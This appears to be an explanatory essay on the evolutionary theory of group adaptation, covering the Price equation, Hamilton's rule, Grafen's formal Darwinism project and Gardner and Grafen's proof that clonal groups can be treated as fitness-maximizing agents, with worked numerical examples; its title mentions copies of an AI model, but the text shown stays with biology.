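# When a group acts as one fitness-maximizing agent: the theory of group adaptation and its bearing on copies of an AI model

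## What does it mean to call a group one adapted agent?

In evolutionary biology, a group adaptation is a trait of a group that natural selection has shaped as if for the group's own reproductive success. An ant colony gathers food, defends itself and founds daughter colonies much as a single animal feeds, fights and breeds. Biologists have argued for more than a century over whether this likeness is more than a figure of speech. Those who think it is more call the colony a superorganism, a group that is itself an organism. In 2009, Gardner and Grafen's *Capturing the superorganism* put the argument in mathematical form. It proved that selection can shape a group as if it were one agent pursuing its own reproduction, with the full result holding for groups of genetically identical members. The theory also bears on artificial intelligence, because developers run many copies of one trained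 model at once.

### Natural selection and fitness

Population geneticists define natural selection as change in gene frequencies caused by differences in reproduction. The frequency of one version of a gene is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. Suppose 30 of 100 beetles carry the green version of a colour gene and 70 carry the brown version. Offspring inherit their parent's version, and green beetles leave two offspring on average while brown beetles leave one. The next generation has 60 green beetles and 70 brown ones, so the frequency of the green version has risen from 0.30 to about 0.46.

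Fitness in this theory means expected reproductive success, which is the number of offspring in the next generation, averaged over chance. An animal with an even chance of leaving four offspring or none has a fitness of two. The averaging matters because genes can also spread by luck, which doesn't produce adaptations such as eyes or wings.

Genes that raise fitness accumulate over many generations, so organisms come to look as if they were designed to survive and reproduce. They can look designed for that purpose without being perfect. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, borrows an old comparison with a pocket watch, whose parts show what it is for even when it is broken.

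### Relatedness and inclusive fitness

Sterile workers in ant and bee colonies do not fit this picture, because they spend their lives raising the offspring of others. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the biologist William Hamilton (1964) gave the standard explanation, which is that a gene can spread when its carrier reproduces and also when relatives who carry copies of it reproduce.

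Relatedness measures how much more likely another individual is to carry the same genes than a random member of the population. Hamilton's values are 1 for members of a clone, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins, and 0 for individuals with negligible kinship.

Hamilton's rule uses these fractions to determine when selection favours a social behaviour. If the behaviour reduces the actor's offspring by C and increases a recipient's by B, and the relatedness between them is r, it spreads when rB − C is greater than zero. For example, suppose a bird's alarm call reduces its own expected offspring by 0.1 and increases a neighbour's by 0.3. Calling spreads if the neighbour is a full sister (r = 1/2), because rB − C is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, but dies out if she is a half-sister (r = 1/4), because it is then 0.075 − 0.10 = −0.025. Hamilton wrote that in the model's world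 nobody would die to save one other person, but anyone would die to save more than two brothers or eight first cousins.

Inclusive fitness turns the rule into a quantity that belongs to an individual. Hamilton calculated it by taking the number of an animal's own offspring, subtracting those due to its neighbours' help, and adding back those lost to its neighbours' harm. He then added the animal's effects on its neighbours' numbers of offspring, each weighted by relatedness. If a bird rears three young, one of them only because of a helper, and enables its full sister to rear two more, its inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + (1/2 × 2), or 3.

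Inclusive fitness counts only the effects that an animal causes, because those are the effects it can control. Gardner points out that among relatives, a gene may be associated with high personal fitness only because its carriers have helpful kin, and selection can then favour a gene that lowers its carrier's fitness. Most evolutionary biologists therefore think that individual adaptations serve to maximize inclusive fitness rather than the individual's own number of offspring.

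### From ant colonies to superorganisms

The idea that a colony is an individual is older than this mathematics. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for getting food, producing offspring and protecting itself, and argued that an ant colony literally meets this definition. A colony keeps its identity, resists fusion with other colonies, and grows to a size typical of its species. The queen and the winged males and females correspond to an animal's germ line, the cells that can give rise to offspring, and the sterile workers correspond to the rest of the body. Colonies can also regenerate: when Wheeler's contemporaries removed all the workers from a young colony, a well-nourished queen would rear a new brood, and in a colony that had lost its queen, a worker would often develop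 ovaries and begin to lay eggs.

Wheeler used the term "organism" in that paper and adopted "superorganism" in later work. His evidence described how colonies function and develop, but did not establish whether selection had built them for the colony's benefit.

Ecologists extended the idea to whole communities of plants and animals. In a 1939 treatise, Frederic Clements and Victor Shelford described these communities as superorganisms because they develop in regular stages. Ten years later, a group of ecologists around Warder Allee and Alfred Emerson in Chicago recast the idea in evolutionary terms, with selection acting on populations and communities as wholes. *The Chicago school of ecology's evolutionary superorganism and the clements-wright connection* (Huneman, 2025) traces this history.

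The decline had several causes. Huneman points to new accounts of how crowding regulates populations, which undercut the Chicago synthesis in the 1950s. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) puts more weight on a growing preference for explanations in terms of genes and kinship. For insect colonies, *The Superorganism Revisited* (Wenseleers, 2009) cites the discovery that workers often manipulate reproduction in ways that benefit themselves and harm the colony. This finding is the most damaging to Wheeler's view, because Wheeler had based it on insect colonies.

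The best-known attack came from the American biologist George C. Williams, in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), call the book a landmark but disagree with its critique of group selection. In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (2024), the biologist David Sloan Wilson credits Williams with making biologists see that adaptations above the level of the individual need special conditions. Selection depends on relative success, so an animal that helps its group but does less well than its neighbours leaves a smaller share of the next generation.

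Williams also warned against inferring an adaptation from a benefit, using deer as an example. In a herd of fleet deer, each deer runs fast because fast deer escape predators. The herd therefore moves fast and loses few animals, but this is a by-product of selection on individual deer. A fleet herd of deer would be one whose organization selection had shaped for the herd's own survival. If some deer stood guard at a risk to themselves while others fed, and if herds had persisted because they contained such guards, a biologist would have grounds to speak of a group adaptation.

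The revival began in 1989 with *Reviving the Superorganism*, by Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober. As Canciani and colleagues describe it, Wilson and Sober held that natural selection gives organisms their functional organization, so a colony on which selection acts strongly enough is also an organism. They proposed testing whether selection between colonies outweighs selection within them. Biologists now looked at the forces of selection on a colony rather than at its physiology, which had been Wheeler's focus.

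### The level of selection and the beneficiary

The 1989 test depends on a link between two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is at which level selection acts, that is, whether genes change in frequency because some groups out-reproduce others or because some members out-reproduce their group mates. The second is for whose benefit selection shapes traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates as many as four questions in this debate and attributes much of the disagreement to writers treating different ones as central.

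The deer example shows that selection between groups does not by itself make a group adapted. In a region with many herds, those with more fast runners lose fewer animals to wolves and out-reproduce the slower herds. This selection between groups favours speed, but the function of speed is still to help the individual deer. Gardner and Grafen discuss the same problem using the example of good eyesight, which is not a social trait. They conclude that "group selection" should name a process, a part of the change in gene frequencies, and that "group adaptation" should name a claim about design, which needs separate proof.

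### The Price equation

The process has an exact description, which the American population geneticist George Price worked out in the early 1970s. For groups of equal size, and leaving aside mutation and any bias in how parents transmit their genes, the equation reads:

w̄ × E(Δp) = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + ave[cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- i labels a group, and j labels a member within a group.
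- pᵢⱼ is the p-score of member j of group i. A p-score is a weighted sum of an individual's genes, with weights that the biologist picks to suit the trait under study. In the simplest case a carrier of one particular gene scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.
- pᵢ is the average p-score in group i, and p is the average in the whole population. With scores of 1 and 0, p is just the frequency of the gene.
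- wᵢⱼ is the fitness of member j of group i, wᵢ is the average fitness in group i, and w̄ is the average in the population.
- Δp is the change in p from one generation to the next, and E averages that change over chance.
- cov is a covariance. To find it, take how far each of two quantities lies from its own average, multiply the two deviations, and average the products. It is positive when high values go with high values and negative when high values go with low ones.
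- ave is an average over all the groups.

The first term on the right measures between-group selection. It is positive when groups with high p-scores have high average fitness. The second term measures within-group selection, which compares members with their own group mates. Gardner and Grafen assume a constant population size, so w̄ equals 1 and drops out of their version.

### A worked example

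In a simple example, a population has two groups of four members each. Group 1 has three cooperators and group 2 has one. Everyone starts with a fitness of 2. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 2, which the four members of its group share equally, so every member, including the cooperator, receives 0.5.

| | Cooperators | Others | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of the others | Group average |
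|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Cooperators have a p-score of 1 and the others have 0. The population average is 0.50 for the p-score and 2.5 for fitness. Group 1 is 0.25 above both averages and group 2 is 0.25 below both. The product of the two deviations is 0.0625 for each group, so the between-group term, which is the average of these products, is +0.0625. It is positive because the more cooperative group has higher average fitness.

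In each group, a cooperator has one fewer offspring than a non-cooperator. The covariance between p-score and fitness is −0.1875 in both groups, so the within-group term is also −0.1875. Adding the between-group term gives −0.125. Dividing by the average fitness of 2.5 gives a change of −0.05, so the cooperators' share falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Counting offspring directly gives the same share, since cooperators leave 9 of the 20.

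Hamilton's rule gives the same result. A cooperator gets back 0.5 from what it produces, so it loses 0.5 overall, and its three group mates gain 1.5 in total. Three of the four cooperators have two cooperators among their three mates, and the fourth has none. On average, half of a cooperator's mates cooperate, which is the same share as in the whole population. Relatedness is therefore zero, and 0 × 1.5 − 0.5 is negative, so selection acts against cooperation. The two methods agree because, as Gardner and Grafen stress, they describe the same process in different ways. The between-group term was positive even though relatedness was zero.

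Wilson and Sober's 1989 test requires selection between groups to outweigh selection within them, but this can happen even when cooperating benefits each cooperator individually. Suppose each cooperator produces 6 instead of 2. The between-group term rises to +0.3125 while the within-group term stays at −0.1875, which meets the test, and cooperation spreads. Each cooperator now gives up 1 and gets back 1.5, so it gains by cooperating whatever happens to its group. This is closer to an adaptation of individuals than to an adaptation of the group.

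In the original example, a group of four cooperators would have an average fitness of 3, and a group with none would have 2. If each group were an agent trying to maximize its own reproduction, cooperation should increase, but selection reduces it. Gardner's example of the opposite case is the Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony of genetically identical units that resembles a jellyfish. Because its members do not differ in their genes, the within-group term is essentially zero, and selection can act only on differences between colonies. Most animal societies lie between these two cases, with members who share some genes and some interests, which raises the question of when a biologist may treat such a group as one agent.

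## How is "maximizing fitness" made exact, and does it hold for single organisms?

Biologists had a mathematical test of fitness maximization for single organisms before anyone applied it to groups. Field biologists often assume that an animal behaves as if it were trying to maximize its fitness, and they use this assumption to predict, for example, how long a bird will feed in one bush. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, most population geneticists doubt that their equations support the assumption. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen tried to connect the assumption to the equations in a series of papers called the formal Darwinism project. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) dealt with organisms that do not affect each other's reproduction, and *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen 2006) extended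 the argument to social behaviour.

The Price equation describes how gene frequencies change, without reference to purpose. Economists use separate mathematics to describe what an agent is trying to achieve. Grafen aimed to prove that the two match closely enough to justify treating an organism as an agent that maximizes something, an idea Grafen calls the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy.

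### Optimization programs

An optimization program is a mathematical statement of a problem that an agent faces. It has three parts:

- The strategy, x, is what the agent does. In biology it is the organism's phenotype, meaning its body and behaviour.
- The strategy set, X, contains every phenotype the organism could have.
- The maximand, g(x), gives each strategy a number, and a higher number is better.

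The program is then "choose x from X to make g(x) as large as possible". A solution is any strategy in X for which no other strategy in X gives a higher value of g.

Grafen's simplest illustration is an animal that feeds in one patch after another. Suppose a bird takes two minutes to fly between bushes and can stay in each for one, two or four minutes, finding 6, 10 or 12 berries. The strategy is the length of stay, and the maximand is berries per minute, counting flight time. The three stays give 6/3 = 2, 10/4 = 2.5 and 12/6 = 2, so the solution is to stay two minutes.

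Gardner and Grafen stress that an optimization program states a goal without implying that anyone reaches it, so the program doesn't imply that real birds stay two minutes. A bird that always stays four minutes has the same program but does worse at it.

A strategy can also be a rule for responding to information. In an example from Grafen's 2006 paper, an animal hears reeds rustling and must eat or hide. Eating is worth 1.05 if the predator is far away and 0.84 if it is near, while hiding is worth 0.9 either way. The best rule is to eat when the chance that the predator is far away exceeds 2/7. An animal that solves this program therefore behaves as if it had correctly worked out the odds from the sound.

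### Scope and potential for selection

Grafen needed two terms to connect such programs to genetics.

There is scope for selection if some gene's frequency would change, on average, between this generation and the next. Grafen counts every conceivable gene, including those that nobody in the population carries.

There is potential for positive selection when the strategy set contains a phenotype that selection would favour if it appeared in the population. This potential can exist even when there is no scope for selection. For example, if every bird stays one minute, selection has no differences to act on, but a rare bird that stayed two minutes would do better than the others.

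### The six links

The 2002 paper proved four statements connecting optimization to selection. Gardner and Grafen later split them into six selection-optimality links. In the table, "optimal" means having the best phenotype in the strategy set.

| Link | If | Then | What the link rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | every organism is optimal | there is no scope for selection | average change in gene frequencies when nobody could do better |
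| II | every organism is optimal | there is no potential for positive selection | a rare new variant spreading through an optimal population |
| III | all organisms fall short equally | there is no scope for selection | selection among organisms that do equally badly |
| IV | all organisms fall short equally | there is potential for positive selection | a shared failing that no better variant could exploit |
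| V | organisms differ in how well they do | there is scope for selection, and each gene's expected change equals its covariance with the relative value of the maximand | genes changing in a direction, or by an amount, that the maximand fails to predict |
| VI | there is neither scope nor potential | every organism is optimal | imperfect organisms in a population with neither scope nor potential |

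Links I and III give the condition for equilibrium, which is that all organisms do equally well. Links II and IV give the condition for stability by separating equilibria that a new variant can invade from those it cannot. Link V gives the direction and size of change when the population is not at equilibrium. Link VI goes in the opposite direction from the other five, from facts about genes to a conclusion about design.

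The birds illustrate this if each bird's expected number of offspring equals its berries per minute. If all stay two minutes, gene frequencies don't change and no variant can spread. If some stay one minute and the rest stay four, all have a fitness of 2, so gene frequencies still don't change, although a two-minute variant would spread. If half stay one minute and half stay two, the covariance between the two-minute gene and fitness is 0.125. Dividing this by the average fitness of 2.25 gives an increase of about 0.056, so the gene's share rises from 0.50 to about 0.56.

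Most of the proofs are short. When all organisms have the same fitness, its covariance with any gene is zero, which gives links I and III. If one organism switched to a better phenotype, a gene found only in that organism would covary positively with fitness, which gives link IV. This cannot happen if no better phenotype exists, which gives link II. Link V comes from the Price equation. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, leave out link VI because it follows from links IV and V. Without scope, the organisms cannot differ in fitness, and without potential as well, they cannot all be suboptimal.

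Grafen expected the links to look obvious to biologists who think in terms of optimization. The hard part was showing that one program, with one maximand, can represent every organism in the population.

### What the links assume

That step, and the links themselves, depend on several assumptions:

- **Fair inheritance.** There is no mutation, and no gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. Gardner and Grafen leave out such processes because they tend to erode adaptation, which makes the model a best case.
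- **Expected success.** The maximand is an average over chance, as fitness is throughout this theory.
- **The same problem for everyone.** Organisms may have good or bad luck, but the luck cannot depend on their genes. This excludes cultural inheritance and differences in parental care.
- **Reachable improvements.** Potential for selection concerns what would happen if a better phenotype appeared. It has practical meaning only if some genetic variant could produce that phenotype.
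- **No frequency dependence.** The value of a phenotype does not depend on how common it is.

The 2002 paper also assumes that no organism's behaviour affects another's reproduction. For animals that live with relatives, Grafen had to change the maximand.

### Why social behaviour changes the maximand

Suppose every animal would have two offspring on its own, and a rare gene makes its carriers help their full sisters. Helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the sister with three more. A carrier's sister also carries the gene half the time, while other animals almost never have a helpful sister. Carriers therefore average 2 − 1 + (1/2 × 3) = 2.5 offspring, compared with 2 for everyone else, so the gene spreads.

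But a carrier that stopped helping would average 3.5 offspring. If the maximand were an animal's own number of offspring, not helping would be optimal in the program, even though selection favors helping. Inclusive fitness avoids this mistake because it leaves out the help an animal receives. Helping changes inclusive fitness by −1 + (1/2 × 3) = +0.5, which is exactly the advantage carriers have over non-carriers.

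In the 2006 paper Grafen obtained this result in general by rearranging the Price equation. An animal's number of offspring depends on the effects it receives from itself and others. Grafen regrouped the same effects according to the animal that causes them. Leaving aside differences in how many gene copies each animal carries, the result is:

cov(p, offspring) = cov(p, inclusive fitness effect) + residual

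inclusive fitness effect of animal i = bᵢᵢ + the sum of r × bᵢⱼ over all other animals j

residual = the sum of [(pⱼ − p̄) − r(pᵢ − p̄)] × bᵢⱼ over all pairs, divided by the number of animals

Here bᵢⱼ is the effect of animal i on the number of offspring of animal j, r is the relatedness between them, pᵢ and pⱼ are their p-scores, and p̄ is the population average. The residual averages to zero if the relative's p-score differs from the average in the same direction as the actor's, but r times as much, which is half as much for full sisters. Without the residual, genes change in frequency according to their covariance with inclusive fitness, and Grafen could prove the links again with inclusive fitness as the quantity being maximized.

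The new proof needs two more assumptions. Effects must be additive, meaning that the help an animal receives from different sources adds up. The actor must also control the effect, meaning that the value of its help does not depend on how well the recipient can use it.

Grafen gives an example in which counting offspring leads to the wrong answer. A female wasp can raise two daughters, or help her sister raise four instead of two. With a relatedness of 3/4 to her sister's daughters, in Grafen's simplified accounting, she gives up 2 and gains 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so helping appears to be the worse choice. But suppose the daughters of each mother start a nest together, and a group of four succeeds 60% of the time while a group of two succeeds only 10% of the time. Counted in successful nests, she gives up 0.1 and gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so helping is the better choice. The third and fourth daughters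 add more to the chance of success than the first two, and the model assumes that such differences do not exist.

Even a single organism is only approximately a unified agent, because its genes are not all selected to maximize the same quantity. In humans, the relatedness of a woman to her full sister is 1/2 for most genes, 3/4 for genes on the X chromosome, and 1 for genes in the mitochondria, which children inherit only from their mothers. A man with one son and one daughter counts as having two offspring for most of his genes, but none for his mitochondrial genes. Grafen argues that people nevertheless look like single agents because genes on the ordinary chromosomes greatly outnumber the others and their effects usually prevail.

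### A population at rest with half its young dying

The best-known difficulty for the claim that selection maximizes fitness arises without social behaviour. In an extreme version given by Okasha and Paternotte, a gene has two versions, A and B, and each organism inherits one copy from each parent. Organisms with one of each (AB) survive, but those with two copies of the same version (AA or BB) die before breeding.

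All the breeding adults are therefore AB. If they mate at random, about 25 of every 100 newborns are AA, 50 are AB and 25 are BB. In a population of constant size, each AB newborn must leave two offspring on average, while the others leave none.

| | Share of newborns | Fitness | Frequency of A within the organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| AB | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| BB | 25% | 0 | 0 |

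The covariance between fitness and A is zero because the AA deaths remove as many copies of A as the BB deaths remove of B. Half the young die in every generation, but gene frequencies stay at 50:50, so the population is at equilibrium even though its members differ greatly in fitness.

The links still hold. Link V correctly predicts no change in A or B. It also requires scope for selection, because the organisms differ. This is why Grafen counts conceivable genes. No gene here is found in all AB organisms and no others, but such a gene would have a covariance of +0.5 with fitness. Link VI does not apply, because there is also potential for selection. A third version, C, whose carriers always survived, would double in frequency each generation while it was rare.

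Sickle-cell anaemia is a real and milder case. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause the anaemia. Selection therefore keeps both versions of the gene in the population, and some people continue to be born with the anaemia.

### Birch's criticism

Birch distinguishes four things people mean when they say that selection maximizes fitness. The claim can be about the average fitness of the population or the behaviour of individuals, and in either case about where selection ends up or the direction in which it pushes. Grafen's claim is about individuals.

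Birch mainly argues against the idea that a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the best feasible phenotype. The sickle-cell case is a stable equilibrium with imperfect organisms, and it has both scope and potential for selection. Birch also describes the reverse case, in which every organism starts as AB, the best phenotype, and AA and BB are worse. There is neither scope nor potential for selection, yet after one round of random mating half the population is AA or BB. The absence of scope and potential is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. According to Birch, the links establish only that organisms are all optimal exactly when scope and potential are both absent, which is much weaker than what field biologists assume.

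Grafen had raised cases like these in 2002. Grafen's answer is that selection builds adaptations by changing gene frequencies, while the reshuffling of genes at mating does not contribute to design. An account of design can therefore leave out the reshuffling, though a full account of the population must include it. In 2014, in a passage Birch quotes, Grafen still held that the links support expecting "something close to fitness maximization" except in particular kinds of circumstances.

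Birch thinks this claims too much, and the hybrid case supports him. The links contain no information about how often a population will be stuck in this way, or for how long. The German biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. On this view, mutations like C eventually free a population from its genetic constraints. Birch replies that this depends on facts about mutation and the environment that no theorem can provide, and that Grafen's model leaves out mutation.

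### Does selection at least push fitness upward?

Gardner defends the claim that natural selection always pushes towards higher fitness. The argument uses a theorem of the British geneticist Ronald Fisher, in which the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, which cannot be negative.

Average fitness can nevertheless fall. Suppose an animal has two offspring, plus one if it is selfish, minus twice the share of selfish animals in the population. Selfish animals always have one more offspring than the others, so selfishness spreads. As the share of selfish animals rises from 0 to 1, average fitness falls from 2 to 1. Gardner attributes the fall to a worsening social environment, and argues that it is no objection to the maximizing view because that view is about individuals. Someone who assumes that individuals maximize their own fitness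 will correctly predict that selfishness spreads.

Birch objects that selection itself causes the worsening, by making selfish animals more common, so Fisher's theorem describes only part of selection's effect. This is a good objection to the claim that selection makes populations fitter, but a weaker one to Gardner's claim about individuals, because at every stage a selfish animal has more offspring than a selfless one.

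Gardner also defends maximization as a research method. Researchers work out what an optimal organism would do and compare it with a real one. A large mismatch usually means they have misunderstood something about the organism. The method's success is good evidence that fitness is a useful guide to what adaptations are for, but this evidence comes from observation rather than from the links.

### When effects do not add up

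Other critics focus on the additivity assumption. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, use a model in which each animal sacrifices itself with probability z, and survivors benefit from altruistic neighbours. An animal's expected number of offspring is proportional to

(1 − z) × (1 + a × zₙ)

where zₙ is its neighbour's probability of self-sacrifice and a is the size of the benefit. Because the terms multiply, a neighbour's sacrifice is worth less to an animal that is likely to sacrifice itself.

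Selection in this model takes the population to the value of z that maximizes log(1 − z) + R × log(1 + az), where R is relatedness. If a is 6 and R is 1/2, that value is 2/9. An individual would have the most offspring by never sacrificing itself, and the population would have the most if everyone's z were 5/12, so selection maximizes neither the individual's offspring nor the population's. Lehmann and Rousset accept that something is maximized in such cases, but they object that it is no longer the animal's fitness or number of offspring and has no clear biological meaning, so describing the animal as an agent adds little insight. They also argue that Grafen's use of inclusive fitness conflicts with established results on which strategies resist invasion.

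*Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) examines games between two players. The difficulty shows up in a small example where two animals with a relatedness of 1/2 can each cooperate. An animal that cooperates lowers its own fitness by 1.5 and raises its partner's by 2. If both cooperate, each gains another 2.

In a population where nobody cooperates, an animal that valued its partner's payoff at half its own would not start cooperating, because −1.5 + (1/2 × 2) = −0.5. But a rare gene for cooperation would spread. Half the time its carriers meet another carrier and receive 2 − 1.5 + 2 = 2.5, and half the time they lose 1.5, so they average +0.5 while everyone else gets 0. Without the bonus, both calculations give −0.5. They differ with the bonus because it depends on both animals, and there is no obvious way to decide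 which of them caused it.

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) likewise found no simple goal that individuals maximize in all social interactions, but they found one for weak selection, where each new gene makes only a small difference. Researchers widely agree that under weak selection, organisms at equilibrium act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. If two animals each cooperate 1% more often, the extra benefit from both doing so at once is proportional to 1% of 1%, which is too small to matter.

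Grafen (2006) concedes that additivity is often unrealistic and that biologists have not settled how to define inclusive fitness without it. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, a response to commentaries on the project, Grafen (2014) rejects every claim of substantive technical error. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, Levin and Grafen reanalyse models in which others had looked for inclusive fitness maximization and not found it. They argue that those models did not use Hamilton's definition, and they set out assumptions under which inclusive fitness applies more widely. They do not dispute that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, predict gene frequencies accurately in a wider range of models. The disagreement is now largely about which quantity best describes what an organism is for, and how much a modeller may assume to keep inclusive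 fitness in that role.

### The standard for groups

Gardner and Grafen require the same six links for groups, with the group as the agent and its expected reproductive success as the maximand. Whatever the underlying genetics, the maximand must predict when gene frequencies stay constant, how each one changes otherwise, and which new variants can invade. A group does not meet this standard merely by working well or by benefiting from some selection between groups.

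In other respects the test is lenient. A group need not be perfect, or even approaching perfection, just as the hybrid population satisfies the links even though half its young die. Organisms themselves pass only in models with fair inheritance and, for social behaviour, additive effects, so real organisms meet the standard approximately. It would be unreasonable to reject a group for also meeting it only approximately.

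In 2006, Grafen doubted that groups would generally pass this test. Complex adaptations need many genes under selection for the same goal, and he thought selection between groups was unlikely to give genes across the genome the same quantity to maximize.

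## When does a group pass the same test?

A group passes the full test when its members are genetically identical, and passes most of it when they all have the same expected reproductive success. Gardner and Grafen proved both results by replacing the organism with the group in the optimization program and working through the six links between selection and optimality again. Both conditions remove the within-group term from the Price equation, so only differences between groups can change gene frequencies.

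### The model

The model divides a large population into M groups of N members. All social behaviour happens within groups. Generations do not overlap, and the population stays the same size. As in Grafen's models of single organisms, there is no mutation and inheritance is fair.

Three assumptions connect genes to group fitness:

- A group's genotype is the list of its members' genotypes, in no particular order, so it doesn't matter which member carries which genes.
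- The group's genotype determines its phenotype, πᵢ, meaning its form and behaviour as a group.
- The group's phenotype determines its expected reproductive success.

In symbols, the expected reproductive success of group i is

wᵢ = W(πᵢ) / W̄

where W is a function that gives each possible phenotype a fitness, and W̄ is the average of W over all the groups. Dividing by W̄ keeps the population size constant. Apart from this scaling, no group affects any other. The model therefore leaves out colonies that raid their neighbours, because the value of soldiers to one colony would then depend on how many soldiers the others had.

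In this model, a group's reproductive success is the average number of offspring per member. A group of four that leaves 12 offspring has a reproductive success of 3, even if it never founds a new group.

### The group as a maximizing agent

Gardner and Grafen then write an optimization program for each group. The agent is the group, its strategy is its phenotype, and the strategy set contains every phenotype a group could have. These definitions leave the maximand open, and Gardner and Grafen chose the group's expected reproductive success because earlier writers on superorganisms had assumed it. The program is "choose πᵢ from the possible group phenotypes to make W(πᵢ) as large as possible". They call this the "group as maximizing agent" analogy.

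The cooperation game from the first section fits this program. Everyone starts with a fitness of 2, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 2, which the four members of its group share. The group's phenotype is its number of cooperators. W rises by 0.25 with each cooperator, from 2 with none to 3 with four, so the solution is four cooperators.

Anyone could write such a program for a crowd of strangers. It reasonably describes a group only if the links connect it to changes in gene frequencies.

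### Two ways to remove selection within groups

In a clonal group, every member has the same genotype and therefore the same p-score. No member's p-score deviates from the group's average, so the within-group covariance is zero, even if some members have more offspring than others.

Under repression of competition, members of a group may differ genetically, but all have the same expected reproductive success. The fitness deviations are therefore zero, which again makes the covariance zero. Honeybee colonies come close to this condition through policing, in which workers stop one another from reproducing.

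The condition concerns expected success, so actual numbers of offspring can be very unequal. Suppose four group mates draw lots, and the winner has 11 offspring while the others have none. Before the draw, each member's expected number of offspring is 2.75, so competition is fully repressed as long as the draw is fair to every genotype. Wilson and Sober's 1989 account required equal actual success, which would rule out any group in which only some members breed.

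Either condition reduces the Price equation to its between-group term:

E(Δp) = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ)

In the original cooperation game, one group had three cooperators and the other had one, and the cooperators' share of the population fell from 0.50 to 0.45. If each group instead divides its reproduction equally among its members, every member of the first group expects 2.75 offspring and every member of the second expects 2.25. Dividing by the population average of 2.5 gives relative fitnesses of 1.1 and 0.9. The covariance between relative fitness and cooperation is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the cooperators' share rises from 0.50 to 0.525.

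Relatedness is still zero in this version, but cooperation spreads because a cooperator no longer bears the loss alone. Each act of cooperation adds a net 1 unit to the group's total, and equal division gives the cooperator a quarter of it. A member can raise its own expected success only by raising the group's.

If the four cooperators instead form one group and the four non-cooperators form the other, each group is uniform, as clonal groups are. The groups' average fitnesses are 3 and 2, and their relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the proportion of cooperators rises from 0.50 to 0.60. This is four times the increase under equal shares, because the groups now differ twice as much in both fitness and proportion of cooperators.

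### From the shorter equation to the links

Most of the links follow from the shorter equation in a line or two.

**Links I and III** hold for the same reason as for single organisms. If all groups are equally fit, whether or not they are optimal, wᵢ is 1 for every group, so its covariance with every gene is zero.

**Link II** states that no rare variant can invade a population of optimal groups. For clonal groups, give each variant a p-score of 1 and each resident a p-score of 0, and let q be the variants' share of the population. The equation becomes

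E(Δq) = q(1 − q)(w_V − w_R)

where w_V and w_R are the average relative fitnesses of variant and resident groups. The residents already have the highest possible fitness, so w_V − w_R cannot be positive and the variant cannot spread. Under repression of competition, a rare variant usually shares its group with residents. It then has the same expected success as the rest of its group, and no group can do better than the optimum.

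**Link V** gives the change in gene frequencies when groups differ. Substituting W(πᵢ)/W̄ for wᵢ in the shorter equation gives

E(Δp) = cov(W(πᵢ)/W̄, pᵢ)

The increases of 0.025 and 0.10 in the game are examples.

**Link IV** states that if all groups fall short equally, at least one new variant would spread. To prove it, Gardner and Grafen also have to produce such a variant, which they can do in the clonal case. All members of a clonal group share one genotype, which determines what the group is like, so some genotype g* must produce the best group. If g* is introduced at a low frequency, the groups made of it have a higher fitness than the residents, so w_V − w_R in the formula for link II is now positive.

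In the game, suppose everyone cooperates in 1% of groups and nobody does in the rest. Average fitness is 2.01, and the cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.01 × 3/2.01, or about 1.5%.

**Link VI** follows from links IV and V, just as it does for single organisms.

| Link | Clonal groups | Repression of competition | General case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: all optimal, so no change | holds | holds | not established |
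| II: all optimal, so no variant spreads | holds | holds | not established |
| III: all equally short, so no change | holds | holds | not established |
| IV: all equally short, so some variant would spread | holds | not established | not established |
| V: change equals covariance with the maximand | holds | holds | not established |
| VI: no change and no possible invader, so all optimal | holds | not established | not established |

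Gardner and Grafen find that, when all six links hold, there is no mathematical difference between a clonal group and an individual organism. An animal's body is a clonal group of cells, because it grows from a single cell and all its cells inherit the same genes, apart from new mutations.

### When members differ and compete

In the general case, members of a group differ in both their genes and their expected success. We then need both terms of the Price equation, and a program that includes only group fitness leaves one of them out.

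Suppose every group of four averages 3 offspring per member, which is the best possible. A rare gene makes its carrier take 0.3 offspring from each of its three group mates. The carrier then has 3.9 offspring and each mate has 2.7, so the group still averages 3. Every group is optimal, but the gene becomes 30% more common each generation while it is rare, which contradicts links I and II. If every group averaged 2.5 instead, the same kind of transfer would contradict link III.

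The original game contradicts link V. Its group averages imply that the cooperators' share should rise by 0.025, but it falls by 0.05. If individuals can only cooperate or not cooperate, a population without cooperators contradicts links IV and VI. A lone cooperator has 1.5 offspring while almost everyone else has 2, so cooperation cannot invade, and the groups stay at an average of 2 offspring when they could reach 3.

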